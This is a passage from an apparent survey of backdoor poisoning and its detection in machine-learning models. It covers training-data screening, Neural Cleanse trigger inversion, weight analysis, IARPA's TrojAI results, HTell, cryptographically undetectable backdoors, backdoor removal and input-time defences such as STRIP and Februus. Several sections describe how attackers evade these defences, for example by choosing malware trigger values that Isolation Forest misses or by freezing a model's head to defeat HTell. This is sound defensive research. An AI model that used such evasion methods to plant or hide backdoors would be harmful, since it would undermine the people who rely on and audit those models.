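To measure this, they put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabelled them all as one class. They then trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. By chance, some halves contained more of the 500 poisoned images than others. The models' output on poisoned images rose steadily with the number of other poisoned images in training, while their output on clean images stayed flat.

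A defender doesn't know which images to count, so the method estimates how much each training image raises the model's output on every other image. Poisoned images raise the model's output on one another, so the method searches for the group that does this most strongly. If the trigger is the strongest feature and the estimates are accurate enough, that group is exactly the set of poisoned images. Finding the strongest group is too slow in practice, so Khaddaj and colleagues use an approximate search and usually remove the 10% of images that appear most often in its results.

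They tested this on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, some with wrong labels and some with correct ones. After screening and retraining, accuracy on images with the trigger was between 83% and 85% in all eight, up from as little as 11%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. On the first version, spectral signatures raised accuracy on triggered images only from 20% to 31%, and activation clustering did not raise it. Both methods had done far better in their inventors' tests, which used other networks and triggers.

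The assumption failed in one of the eight cases, where 5% of the images were poisoned. Each model was trained on a random half of the training set, which held about 1,250 poisoned images. The models learned the trigger so well from these that one more example made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Khaddaj and colleagues measured how well strength picked out the poisoned images using AUROC, a score on which 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. The score was 0.61, but it rose to 0.99 when they trained the models on 30% of the data, with about 750 poisoned images in each set.

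This failure exposes a gap in the justification. If an attack works, the output must rise at some point as the number of poisoned images in training goes from none to all of them, but not necessarily at the number where the defender measures. A defender who doesn't know how much poison there is would have to try several sizes, and each attempt may require training another 100,000 models.

The assumption also fails if a natural feature is stronger than the planted one, and the method then removes clean images. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that such a feature would make a better trigger, so there is no reason for a defence to remove the planted one instead. This is a fair answer for a developer who wants a model that is hard to manipulate, but not for one who wants to know whether someone tampered with the data. None of the eight cases used Qi and colleagues' adaptive attack.

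### A trigger made of table columns

Small local changes can also poison data other than images. Many malware detectors use a table with a row for each program and columns for properties of its file. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, studied an attacker who overwrites the values in 17 of 2,381 columns in one dataset, or 19 of 2,568 in a newer one, for harmless programs that make up 1% of the training data. The attacker keeps these programs' correct label, "harmless". A detector trained on this data may let malware through if it has the same values in those columns.

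These columns matter for the ordinary task, unlike the black corner of an MNIST digit. The attacker chooses them because they influence the detector most, so a defender could not ignore them without losing accuracy.

Utomo and colleagues kept the columns fixed and varied only the values written into them. They looked for the poison with Isolation Forest, an algorithm that splits a table at random and flags rows that end up alone after few splits. In the results below, the attacker altered harmless programs that already resembled malware.

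| Values the attacker writes | Older data: attack success | Older data: poison found | Newer data: attack success | Newer data: poison found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest values | 97.9% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| High values (95th percentile) | 93.7% | 6.3% | 92.7% | 29.1% |
| Low-influence values that occur together | 79.3% | 1.1% | 98.9% | 10.3% |
| Values typical of harmless programs | 42.7% | 0% | 67.2% | 0% |

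The success rates are for detectors trained with all of the poison left in. Rare values gave the strongest attack, but a developer who ran the screening first would have removed every altered row. The screening caught none of the rows altered with values typical of harmless programs, but these produced a much weaker backdoor. Spectral signatures gave similar results, finding 59% to 98% of the poison for the most conspicuous choices and less than 10% for the two middle rows of the table.

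However, an attacker can sometimes avoid detection without giving up much success. High values were only a few percentage points less successful than rare ones. An older rule, which builds up a combination of values already found together in harmless programs, succeeded 86.9% of the time on the older dataset with none of its poison found, better than the third row on both success and detection. Success also depended on which programs the attacker chose. When the attacker picked harmless programs at random from the newer dataset, no set of values succeeded more than 18% of the time.

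Utomo and colleagues changed rows in a table. They did not build working programs with these values, and doing so may be harder. They also tested only one type of detector, based on decision trees.

### How current methods compare

Newer screening methods use other signs of poison. Wu and colleagues list several, including how quickly a network learns an example, whether the prediction for that example stays the same when the network is changed, and whether the picture matches its label. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has the most extensive recent comparison. It tested eight existing methods and a new one of its own against twelve attacks on three sets of small images, running each test ten times.

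On every dataset, each of the eight existing methods found less than 80% of the poisoned examples in at least one attack. Four of them failed on CIFAR-10 even against the plain patch that Gu and colleagues used in 2017. The table shows SCR and the four existing methods that did best against that patch.

| Method | Plain patch, CIFAR-10 | All attacks, CIFAR-10 | All attacks, CIFAR-100 | All attacks, TinyImageNet |
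|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSBD | 100% | 74.1% | 54.8% | 53.0% |
| SAM-Beatrix | 96.6% | 83.2% | 68.8% | 77.8% |
| Confusion Training | 95.2% | 80.3% | 62.0% | 87.0% |
| SPECTRE | 94.8% | 86.0% | 65.6% | 66.1% |
| SCR | 98.2% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The figures are the average share of poisoned images found. SPECTRE had an unrealistic advantage, because Yang and colleagues gave it the poisoned class and the number of poisoned images to look for. PSBD had a perfect score on the plain patch, but it also wrongly flagged 11% of the clean images.

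SCR also looks for separation, but first subtracts what is normal for each image. It needs 30 trusted images per class. For every suspect image, it finds the weighted average of the trusted images' representations that is closest to the suspect image's representation, and keeps the difference. An unusual but clean picture of a dog may be close to some weighted average of other dogs, while a trigger should remain in the difference. SCR then checks whether many differences in a class point the same way, and whether this shift is far larger than in other classes. If so, it removes the images that lie furthest along the shared direction. Replacing the weighted average with a plain class average cut the share of poisoned images found on TinyImageNet from 99.8% to 44.4%.

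SCR wrongly removed fewer than 2% of clean images on average, but these losses are concentrated. On CIFAR-100 the rate was 0.43%, or about 215 images. If they all come from the attacked class, as in Yang and colleagues' worked example, that class loses over 40% of its 500 images. After retraining, accuracy on the attacked class was 86.3%, compared with 89.9% when the researchers removed exactly the poisoned images. Retraining removed the backdoor, with attack success below 1% on all three datasets. On datasets with no poison, SCR removed nothing.

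The twelve attacks include the whole-image version of Qi and colleagues' adaptive attack but not the patch version. SCR found at least 98.6% of the whole-image version's poison. That test was somewhat easy, because on CIFAR-10 it used about 500 mislabelled images, more than three times as many as Qi and colleagues had used, and a larger number makes the attack easier to detect. SCR finds the poisoned class by comparing it with the others, so it also assumes that the attacker targets a single class.

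Most methods were also developed for classes of equal size, which real datasets seldom have. *RPP* (2026) presents a screening method for unequal classes that has a mathematical guarantee, apparently the first for finding poisoned training examples.

Any new method's reported results warrant caution. In a 2025 review of 183 papers on backdoor defences of all kinds, Abad and colleagues found that more than 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and only about 20% on the full ImageNet. Few papers considered clean-label attacks, and almost none tested an attacker who knew the defence. When the reviewers ran a selection of defences on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks, the defences performed well below their published figures.

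## Blind tests of methods that inspect a finished model

Someone who downloads a trained model, or buys one from a contractor, usually gets no training data to screen. They have the network's weights and perhaps some labelled images, which a backdoored model will classify correctly. To check for a backdoor, they can search for an input pattern that would trigger it, or look for traces that poisoning leaves in the weights. Researchers mostly test such methods on models they have poisoned themselves, but a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, tested them on thousands of models that the competing teams never saw.

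### Searching for the smallest trigger

Trigger inversion works backwards from a model to a pattern that could be the attacker's trigger. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) relies on the shortcut that a backdoor creates. If a 16-pixel patch makes a network classify any digit as a 7, then the smallest change that turns any digit into a 7 is at most 16 pixels. Turning every digit into a 4, which the attacker did not target, should take a much larger change.

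For each label t, the method searches for a mask m and a pattern p that minimise

L(t, f((1 − m) * x + m * p)) + λ|m|

over a set of clean images x. Here f is the model, L is the loss and |m| is the sum of the mask's values. The loss is small when the patched images receive the label t, and the other term penalises large masks. The mask's values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the search can adjust them gradually. It also adjusts λ as it goes, to keep more than 99% of the images classified as t.

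This search returns a mask for every label, whether or not anyone poisoned the model. To decide whether a mask is abnormally small, the method calculates

anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between the sizes and their own median. The constant puts the index on the scale of standard deviations if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The method flags a label if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

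Suppose the masks for ten labels have sizes 12, 60, 65, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80, 85 and 90. The median is 73.5 and the MAD is 7.5. The smallest mask has an index of 5.5, so the method flags its label. The next smallest has an index of 1.2 and passes.

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored networks that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces, along with clean versions. The index was above 3 for every backdoored network and below 2 for every clean one. In the four networks poisoned with a white square, the recovered pattern appeared in the same corner as the original and looked roughly like it. The other two were backdoored by an attack that tunes the trigger to particular neurons. For these, the search found patterns in different places from the real triggers and less than a sixth of their size. Inversion can therefore expose a backdoor without recovering the attacker's pattern.

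The method can miss a backdoor if the trigger is large or if the attacker targets many labels, because the target's mask no longer stands out. On traffic signs, it failed when a square trigger covered more than about 19% of the image, or when more than 8 of the 43 labels had their own triggers. It also assumes that the trigger works on images of every class. If the trigger works only on stop signs, the defender has to search each pair of source and target labels, or 1,806 pairs for 43 labels.

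### Traces in the weights

Weight analysis examines a suspect model's weights without running the model on any inputs. The defender collects models known to be clean or poisoned and summarises the weights in each layer with figures such as their average, spread and largest value. The defender then trains an ordinary classifier to separate the two groups using these figures.

In the last layer of a typical network, each label has its own row of weights, which multiply the features from earlier layers. The row for the attacker's target label has to give a high score to any image that contains the trigger, whatever its class. A team at the University of California, San Diego, found that this row therefore tends to accumulate unusually large positive weights. A standard test for a single outlier can then identify the row by comparing the sum of each row's weights.

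Once the defender has trained the classifier, checking another model takes very little computation. However, the method needs a good collection of reference models, and it produces only a probability that the model is poisoned, whereas trigger inversion produces a pattern that a person can paste onto new images and test. Weight analysis is also less reliable on large networks, where many tiny changes can add up to a backdoor without any of them being unusual.

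### The TrojAI competition

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of IARPA's TrojAI programme, describes a series of competitive rounds that began in 2020. Over the programme, the evaluators prepared 19,264 models, about half with backdoors. In each round they released some labelled models for teams to use in developing their detectors and withheld the rest. Teams sent their software to NIST, which ran it on isolated machines without internet access and published the scores.

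The early image models classified traffic signs placed on street photographs. Some were triggered by a coloured polygon on the sign or in the background. Others were triggered by an Instagram-style colour filter over the whole picture, which a search for a small mask is poorly suited to find. A model could have up to four triggers, and some triggers worked only on one class of sign, in one position or in one colour. During training, the evaluators also pasted polygons onto other classes and kept the correct labels, so that the model could not simply learn to recognise the polygon.

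These restricted triggers made exhaustive searches slow. A team led by Purdue University developed K-Arm, which works on one candidate label at a time and favours those whose masks are small or shrinking quickly. It sometimes picks other candidates at random, in case the real target's mask shrinks slowly at first. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods, including Neural Cleanse.

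Later rounds covered object detection, text, game-playing agents, malware detection and large language models. The evaluators also released fewer example models, sometimes only one clean and one poisoned, to see whether detectors could work with so few.

### Results on image models

The programme first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, and later by AUROC, which depends only on how well a detector ranks poisoned models above clean ones. The table shows the AUROC figures Reese and colleagues report for the image rounds.

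| Round | Task | Trigger inversion, best team | Trigger inversion, weakest team listed | Weight analysis, best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classification | 0.91 | – | – |
| August 2020 | Classification | 0.91 | 0.71 | – |
| December 2020 | Classification | 0.92 | 0.65 | – |
| February 2021 | Classification | 0.93 | 0.61 | – |
| August 2022 | Object detection | 0.96 | – | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Classification | 0.86 | – | 0.99 |
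| February 2023 | Object detection | 0.93 | – | 0.75 |

The best teams detected most backdoors, but teams using the same general approach got very different results. In the August 2020 round, the weakest team listed had an AUROC well above chance, but its cross-entropy was 6.19, much worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by answering "50%" for every model. Its detector ranked models moderately well but sometimes assigned a probability near 100% to a wrong answer. Such errors matter to a customer, who usually has one model to judge and no group to rank it against.

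Weight analysis did better than trigger inversion in September 2022 and much worse in February 2023. Reese and colleagues conclude that inversion was arguably the most successful approach overall, particularly as models grew. One reason weight analysis did well in some rounds is that the evaluators had started from publicly available trained networks, so a detector could subtract the original weights and examine only what had changed. Networks trained from scratch start from different random weights, so they have no common original to subtract.

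### Sensitivity and overfitting

A detector's settings could change its results considerably. The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so two networks can do the same calculation with their weights in different places. To account for this, one team sorted the weights by value before comparing networks. Sorting raised AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 on another competition's digit-reading networks, which were trained from scratch, but lowered it from 1.0 to 0.80 on ResNets from TrojAI's September 2022 round. The best setting therefore depended on how the suspect model had been trained, which a customer may not know.

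The evaluators also studied which properties of a suspect model affected detection. They took 14 successful detectors from the February 2021 round and trained a decision tree to imitate each one. Changing the network's architecture shifted a detector's accuracy by only about half a percentage point on average, while changing the share of images that carried the trigger shifted it by about 8 points. The evaluators concluded that a trigger planted in more of the data was harder to detect, but Qi and colleagues found the opposite when they screened training data. The analysis used only about 300 models, while the properties could be combined in some 900 million ways, so this result may not hold more widely.

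Detectors in the February 2021 round often did better on the released models than on the withheld test models, a sign of overfitting. For example, three early entries from one team did very well on the released models and poorly on the test models. Teams could submit new versions repeatedly and see their test scores, so the evaluators kept another set of models in reserve. The detectors did about as well on the reserve set as on the test set, which suggests that teams had not tuned them to the test models.

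Many good detectors failed when the evaluators ran them on models from other rounds, although all the rounds involved classifying images. None of the Purdue team's December 2020 entries worked well on the February 2021 models. By February, some of the team's entries also did well on the August 2020 models and reasonably well on the December ones. A customer's model could differ from a detector's reference models far more than the models in one TrojAI round differed from those in the next.

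### Probing the last layers with random numbers

HTell, a recent detector, needs no images and does not search for a trigger. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) divide a network into a backbone, which turns an image into a list of features, and a head, which turns the features into a label. They propose that a backdoor enlarges the region of feature space that the head assigns to the attacker's target, so random lists of features should land in that region unusually often.

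HTell feeds a batch of random feature lists directly into the head. For most architectures, it then averages the probability given to each label,

r(i) = (p₁(i) + p₂(i) + … + p_N(i)) / N

where p_n(i) is the probability of label i for the nth random list. If the largest average exceeds a threshold, HTell reports a backdoor and names that label as the target. The random numbers have to suit the network. If its features are never negative, HTell usually draws numbers between 0 and 1, and otherwise it draws them from a normal distribution centred on zero. With the wrong choice for one architecture, EfficientNet, the detection rate fell from 97% to 63%.

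In the main test, on 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean image classifiers, HTell detected 99.03% of the backdoors and wrongly flagged 2.11% of the clean models. It took about 13 milliseconds per model. On a smaller selection from the same collection, Neural Cleanse found every backdoor in the digit classifiers but only 53% to 61% of those in the other three groups. Many of those backdoors used triggers other than patches, which Neural Cleanse was not designed to find. Neural Cleanse needed more than 24 hours for one large network.

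HTell also detected all 44 models poisoned with the patch version of Qi and colleagues' adaptive attack, which had evaded four methods of screening training data. Evidently, an attack can hide poisoned examples among clean ones and still be detectable in the finished model.

These results come from HTell's inventors, not from a blind contest. HTell needs no data from the suspect model, but the inventors set its thresholds for each architecture using 85 clean and 485 backdoored models. Most of the attacks used a 10% poisoning rate. In a separate test on ResNets of three sizes, HTell found all 48 backdoors at that rate and 43 of 48 at 1%.

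An attacker who controls training and knows about HTell can evade it. Yu and colleagues trained clean models, froze their heads and then trained the backbones on poisoned data. HTell detected only 10.7% of the resulting backdoors on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on traffic signs, while clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Probing one block earlier raised detection to about 90%. An attacker could perhaps freeze that block too, but the researchers did not test this. Someone who can only add images to another developer's dataset cannot freeze parts of the model, so HTell may be more useful against such an attacker.

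### Triggers that nobody planted

Reese and colleagues use the term natural trojans for triggers that arise without any tampering, like the tennis ball in Khaddaj and colleagues' experiments. Anyone who finds one can exploit it like a planted trigger.

Neural Cleanse had a related problem in its first tests. In the poisoned network that recognised 1,283 faces, it flagged the attacker's target but also 23 labels that nobody had poisoned. With so many labels, about 29 clean ones would fall below the cut-off by chance if mask sizes were normally distributed, although the method flagged none in the clean version of this network. Wang, Yao and colleagues point out that the 23 labels were easier to attack than the others, so flagging them was useful even though they had not been poisoned.

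Natural triggers caused many false alarms in TrojAI's August 2020 round. The models in that round had not gone through adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist deliberately altered examples by training it on them. Without this training, a search for triggers can find strong patterns that are simply part of how the model distinguishes two classes.

To make planted triggers easier to tell apart from natural ones, the evaluators made their models as accurate and as resistant to run-time attacks as was reasonable. A small pattern with a large effect was then more likely to be a planted one. Teams still had to add filters to remove false alarms, many of which came from ordinary classification errors. A model downloaded from the internet may not have been prepared this way, so a detector could raise more false alarms on it than in the competition.

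The evaluators also looked for natural trojans directly, by searching for possible weak points in models trained without poison and then probing those points with adversarial patches. They found weaknesses that an inspector who did not know a model's history could mistake for planted triggers.

One of the Purdue team's methods, Ex-Ray, tries to separate the two by asking whether a trigger imitates a real difference between classes. Suppose a search has found a pattern that makes the model label pictures of Alex as Brian. Ex-Ray works as follows:

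1. Record how the neurons in one layer respond to clean pictures of Alex and of Brian.
2. Find the smallest group of neurons for which swapping the responses turns Alex into Brian and Brian into Alex. If the two men differ only in their noses, these neurons should respond to noses.
3. Find the corresponding group for pictures of Alex with and without the pattern.
4. If the two groups overlap substantially, treat the pattern as natural. Otherwise, treat it as planted.

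Adding Ex-Ray improved overall accuracy by 25% for Neural Cleanse and by 17% to 41% for another scanner. Ex-Ray assumes that attackers choose patterns unrelated to the real differences between classes. It could therefore classify a trigger as natural if the trigger is a real feature, such as a nose shaped like Brian's.

Finding a small trigger is good evidence that a model is vulnerable, but much weaker evidence that someone poisoned it. How much weaker depends on how often clean models of the same kind have triggers that small, and on how common poisoning is. About half of TrojAI's models were poisoned, which is surely far above the rate among models that people download.

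HTell looks for a different sign of poisoning, but its error rates show how much the proportion of poisoned models matters. If half of all models were poisoned, 98% of the models it flagged would be poisoned. If only 100 models out of 100,000 were poisoned, HTell would flag about 99 of them and roughly 2,100 clean models, so fewer than 5% of the flagged models would be poisoned. A flag could still be useful for choosing models to inspect more closely, but it would not justify accusing a supplier.

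Better evidence would come from training the same architecture on trusted data and checking whether the weakness disappears. A customer with only the finished model usually can't do this. They may still reject the model, but changing supplier may not help if any network trained for the same task would have a similar flaw.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A detector may also find nothing wrong with a backdoored model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor from every efficient test if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe.

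One of their constructions works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The trainer adds a signature check to the model. To use the backdoor, the attacker slightly changes an input so that the changes encode a valid signature for the rest of it. The model then gives the answer the attacker chose. On all other inputs, it behaves exactly like the model without the backdoor.

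A defender who can run both the honest and the backdoored model on any inputs they like would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two differ. The proof therefore assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as does much of the security of the internet. The signature also changes with the input, so there is no single mask and pattern that works on every image for a search like Neural Cleanse's to find. The guarantee covers only defenders who run the model without examining its internal structure, where they might notice the signature check.

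Another construction hides the backdoor even from a defender who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to models that compute many random features and train only the weights that combine them. An honest trainer draws the numbers that define these features from a normal distribution, but a dishonest trainer draws them from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret direction. Moving any input a short way in that direction changes the model's answer. To tell the two distributions apart, a defender would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

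These theorems rule out an efficient test that can certify any model as free of backdoors, whoever trained it. They do not rule out detecting ordinary patch triggers, many of which TrojAI's detectors found. Both constructions require the attacker to control how the model is built, so someone who only contributes poisoned images cannot use them. The proof about a defender with full access does not cover ordinary deep networks trained in the usual way.

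### Removing a backdoor

If detection can't be guaranteed, a defender could try to remove any backdoor without first establishing that there is one. Reese and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser and colleagues as evidence that this may be practical. TrojAI added rounds on removal late in the programme and scored entries by

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × C₁/C₀

where A is the attack success rate, C is clean accuracy, and 0 and 1 mark the values before and after treatment. For a clean model, the first factor is set to 1, so treatment can only lower the score by damaging accuracy.

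On image classifiers, simply pruning weights scored 0.52. Attacks still succeeded 24% of the time, and accuracy on clean images fell to 71% in the poisoned models and 51% in the clean ones. A team led by the research institute SRI scored 0.97 with a separate network that corrects the suspect model's internal responses while it runs. Attacks succeeded 7% of the time, and accuracy on clean images was at least 96%. The team trained the correcting network on 288 earlier TrojAI models, half of them poisoned with patches, so it might work less well against an unfamiliar kind of trigger.

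Trigger inversion can also help remove a backdoor. Wang, Yao and colleagues pasted each recovered pattern onto a fifth of a small set of clean images, kept the correct labels and trained the model on the set for one pass. In the four networks poisoned with white squares, the original trigger's success rate fell from at least 97% to between 0.1% and 6.7%. Training on clean images without the pattern left the success rate at 93% or more.

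Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without damaging normal performance remains unsolved. Even after a treatment seems to work, a defender can't be sure that no other trigger remains. Wang, Yao and colleagues planted nine triggers for the same label in one traffic-sign network, and a single round of detection and retraining dealt with only one. Three rounds brought all nine below 5%, but the researchers could confirm this only because they had planted the triggers themselves.

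## Experiments on finding the patched region of an input

A defender who can't be sure that a model is clean can still check each input as it arrives. The check must work on a single image, often within a fraction of a second, without knowing what the patch looks like. The defender can use the model itself, which responds more strongly and more uniformly to a working patch than to ordinary content. Three methods from 2018 and 2019 rely on this response. Many later methods use a separate program that recognises patches by their appearance.

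### Moving the suspect region to other images

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, look for the region that decides an image's label and test whether it would also decide the label of other images. The method needs about 100 clean images and no examples of attacks:

1. Classify the input and record its label, y.
2. Split the image into segments, classify each one separately, and keep the two most confident labels other than y. These usually belong to real objects in the scene.
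3. Make a heatmap of the regions that raise the score for y, and keep the pixels above 15% of its maximum.
4. Make a heatmap for each of the other two labels and subtract it, so that a face or a road sign near the patch drops out.
5. Paste the remaining region onto the clean images and count how many receive the label y.
6. Fill the same region with random noise, paste that onto the clean images, and record the model's average confidence.

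The heatmaps come from a technique called Grad-CAM. A late layer of the network produces a set of coarse grids A₁, A₂ and so on, each showing where one learned feature appears in the image. For the label y,

heatmap = positive part of (a₁A₁ + a₂A₂ + …)

where a₁ measures how much the score for y would rise if the values in A₁ increased slightly, averaged over the grid.

Steps 5 and 6 give two numbers. A small patch should score high on both, because most images it is added to take its label, and noise of the same size hides little of them. An ordinary region usually scores low on at least one. Chou and colleagues plot the two numbers for clean images, fit a curve along the upper edge of the points, and flag any input that lies more than a set distance above it.

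| Attack | Successful attacks detected | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger planted by editing the weights of a face-recognition network | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Flower sticker on stop signs, using a poisoned detector from Gu and colleagues | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial patch on an unpoisoned network | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| Printed adversarial patch, filmed beside a banana | 93.7% | 9.8% |

The same procedure detects both triggers and adversarial patches because it tests how a region affects the model, regardless of why the model responds to it. Chou and colleagues think the road-sign results were worse because that network's grids were smaller, which made the heatmaps coarser. With the printed patch, nearly one in ten clean frames raised a false alarm, but a majority vote over ten frames removed the errors in that video.

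The method assumes that the patch is a single compact region that works on most images. A patch tailored to one photograph would not produce the same label on others, and Chou and colleagues leave such attacks to future work. The check took about 2.5 seconds per image, mostly for segmentation, and they consider this too slow for driving.

### A sticker, a toaster and a tennis ball

Suppose a sticker covers 3% of a stop sign and a poisoned model labels the sign "speed limit". The heatmap peaks over the sticker, but because the grid is coarse, the extracted region is slightly larger, about 5% of the image. When the method pastes this region onto 100 clean pictures of other signs, the model labels 94 of them "speed limit". When the method pastes noise in the same place instead, the model's average confidence is 96%. If the model's confidence is at most 70% for clean regions that change the label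 of more than half the pictures, this point lies far above the curve and the method flags the sign.

An ordinary photograph might contain a toaster that fills 40% of the frame. When the toaster is pasted onto 100 other pictures, it covers most of each one, and the model labels 90 of them "toaster". A rule that only counted changed labels would wrongly flag the photograph. But pasting noise of the same size also hides most of each picture, so the model's confidence falls to perhaps 35%, and the photograph passes.

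The noise test keeps large natural objects from being flagged as patches, but it can also miss large patches. Chou and colleagues found that a partly transparent patch covering more than 35% of the image could fall below the detection curve and still succeed 90% of the time.

A small, distinctive object, such as the tennis ball in Khaddaj and colleagues' experiments, is harder to distinguish from a malicious patch. A ball covering 4% of a picture of a lawn might change the model's predictions for 70 out of 100 other pictures when pasted onto them, while a patch of noise of the same size would barely affect the model's confidence. The method would then flag the lawn photograph even though it is genuine and its label is reasonable.

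### Blending the input with other images

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, do not look for a region. They blend the whole input with other images and check whether the model becomes less certain:

1. Blend the input with each of N clean images. Most of the tests used 100.
2. For each blend, take the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on that the model gives to the possible labels, and calculate the entropy −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).
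3. Average the entropy over all the blends.
4. Flag the input if the average is at or below a threshold.

Entropy is 0 when the model gives one label all the probability and 2 bits when it divides the probability equally among four. Blending a clean picture of an 8 with a 3 should produce high entropy. If the 8 carries a strong trigger, entropy stays low because the model gives nearly all the probability to the attacker's label, whatever the other picture shows.

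The defender can set the threshold using clean images alone. On MNIST, the average entropy of clean digits had a mean of 0.196 and a standard deviation of 0.074. If these values are normally distributed, a defender who accepts false alarms on 1% of clean inputs sets the threshold about 2.3 standard deviations below the mean, at roughly 0.025.

At this false-alarm rate, STRIP missed 1.85% of the digits with a nine-pixel square trigger, but none of the triggered images in four other tests on digits, small photographs and traffic signs. The miss rate of less than 1% in the paper's abstract is an average over these tests. Accepting false alarms on 3% of clean digits cut the misses for the square to 0.75%. On traffic signs, ten blends were enough and added about 6 milliseconds.

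Gao and colleagues describe the score as the randomness of the predicted labels, but their formula averages the model's uncertainty about each individual blend. If a clean image's blends received ten different labels, each with complete confidence, the score would be 0 and the image would be flagged. The method works because models are usually uncertain about blended images.

STRIP relies on the trigger overriding everything else in the picture. The trigger's size matters much less, and the method made no errors on a faint Hello Kitty pattern covering the whole image. However, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a trigger that works only on certain classes can escape detection. STRIP also doesn't show where the trigger is, and their tests did not include adversarial patches.

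In *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection*, Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023) compare triggers with ordinary features by pasting regions between images. They assume the defender sees only the labels a model returns and has about 30 clean images. They paste the centre of the suspect image into each clean image, and the centre of each clean image into the suspect one, using 16 sizes of region. They then count how often each altered image keeps its original label and how often it takes the label of the image pasted into it.

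Pasting in both directions helps detect triggers in different places. When the centre of the suspect image is pasted onto clean images, a trigger in the middle is copied too and changes their labels. When another picture's centre is pasted over the original object in the suspect image, a trigger in the corner remains and keeps the label fixed. Neither test suits a faint trigger spread over the whole image, so Fu and colleagues also add random noise and check whether the label changes. A detector trained on the scores of clean images then flags unusual combinations of scores.

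### Removing the region and filling it in

Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019), in *Februus*, try to recover the correct answer instead of rejecting a suspicious input:

1. Make a Grad-CAM heatmap for the label the model predicts.
2. Replace the most influential region with a plain block of colour.
3. Fill in the block with a generative network that has learned to repair clean images with random pieces missing.
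4. Classify the repaired image.

Februus removes and repairs part of every input, so it has no rule for deciding whether an input is poisoned. The defender only has to decide how much to remove. Doan and colleagues remove as much as they can while keeping the loss of accuracy on clean test images below 2%. The repair step matters because removal alone can lower accuracy by up to 10%.

| Task | Attack success before and after | Accuracy on clean images before and after | Accuracy on triggered images after |
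|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 100% to 0.25% | 90.79% to 90.18% | 90.08% |
| German traffic signs | 100% to 0% | 96.78% to 95.13% | 96.64% |
| Belgian traffic signs | 100% to 0.12% | 97.04% to 95.60% | 96.98% |
| Faces | 100% to 0% | 91.86% to 91.79% | 91.78% |

The method relies on the trigger being the most influential part of the image and on the surroundings containing enough information to repair the image. When a trigger covered a quarter of a German traffic sign, the attack succeeded only 1.93% of the time after treatment, but accuracy fell to 80.61% because too much of the sign was missing. For a trigger that worked only on certain people's faces, treatment reduced the attack's success rate from 97.95% to 15.24%. Treatment took 6 to 30 milliseconds per image. Doan and colleagues added the triggers digitally, so these results do not include the effects of printing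 or a camera.

The SRI team, whose correcting network did well in the TrojAI programme, also built a network that rejects suspicious inputs. Reese and colleagues report that it scored 0.79 for fidelity and that attacks still succeeded 20% of the time. The correcting network did better partly because it reduced the harm from triggered inputs that the rejection network would have let through.

### Influence and trustworthiness

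A heatmap shows which parts of an image the model relied on for one label. It doesn't show where those pixels came from or whether they are good evidence for the label. In an unaltered photograph of a stop sign, the letters may have the most influence and be fully trustworthy. If a faulty sensor fills part of the sky with random values, those pixels can't be trusted, but the heatmap may not highlight them because the sky doesn't affect the label.

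Februus treats a region's influence on the model's prediction as a sign of tampering. On both sets of traffic signs, accuracy after treatment was more than a percentage point higher on images that had carried a trigger than on clean ones. This is probably because the method removes the sticker from a triggered image, but removes the part of the sign most useful for classification from a clean one.

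Pasting a region onto other images tests whether its influence on the model depends on its surroundings. This can't establish that the region was tampered with, because some ordinary objects, such as tennis balls, can also influence the model regardless of their surroundings. Heatmaps also can't explain a prediction that an attack has suppressed. If a patch stops an object detector from detecting a person, there is no predicted box to trace back to the input. Reese and colleagues caution that influence maps may not be suitable for object detection, where triggers usually don't show up as clear anomalies.

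Evidence about whether an input can be trusted has to come at least partly from outside the model. For example, a second camera might show the same sign without a sticker, or a record of the file's handling might show that someone edited it.

### Programs that recognise patches by their appearance

Defences for object detectors often look for the patch directly, then mask it or paint over it. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) describes how several of them find it. LGS looks for sharp changes between neighbouring pixels, and Jedi looks for areas of high entropy, where pixel values are unusually disordered. SAC uses a network trained to outline patches pixel by pixel, and NAPGuard uses a detector trained to find them. *PatchBlock* (2026), designed for small devices, picks out regions that are statistical outliers and simplifies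 their content.

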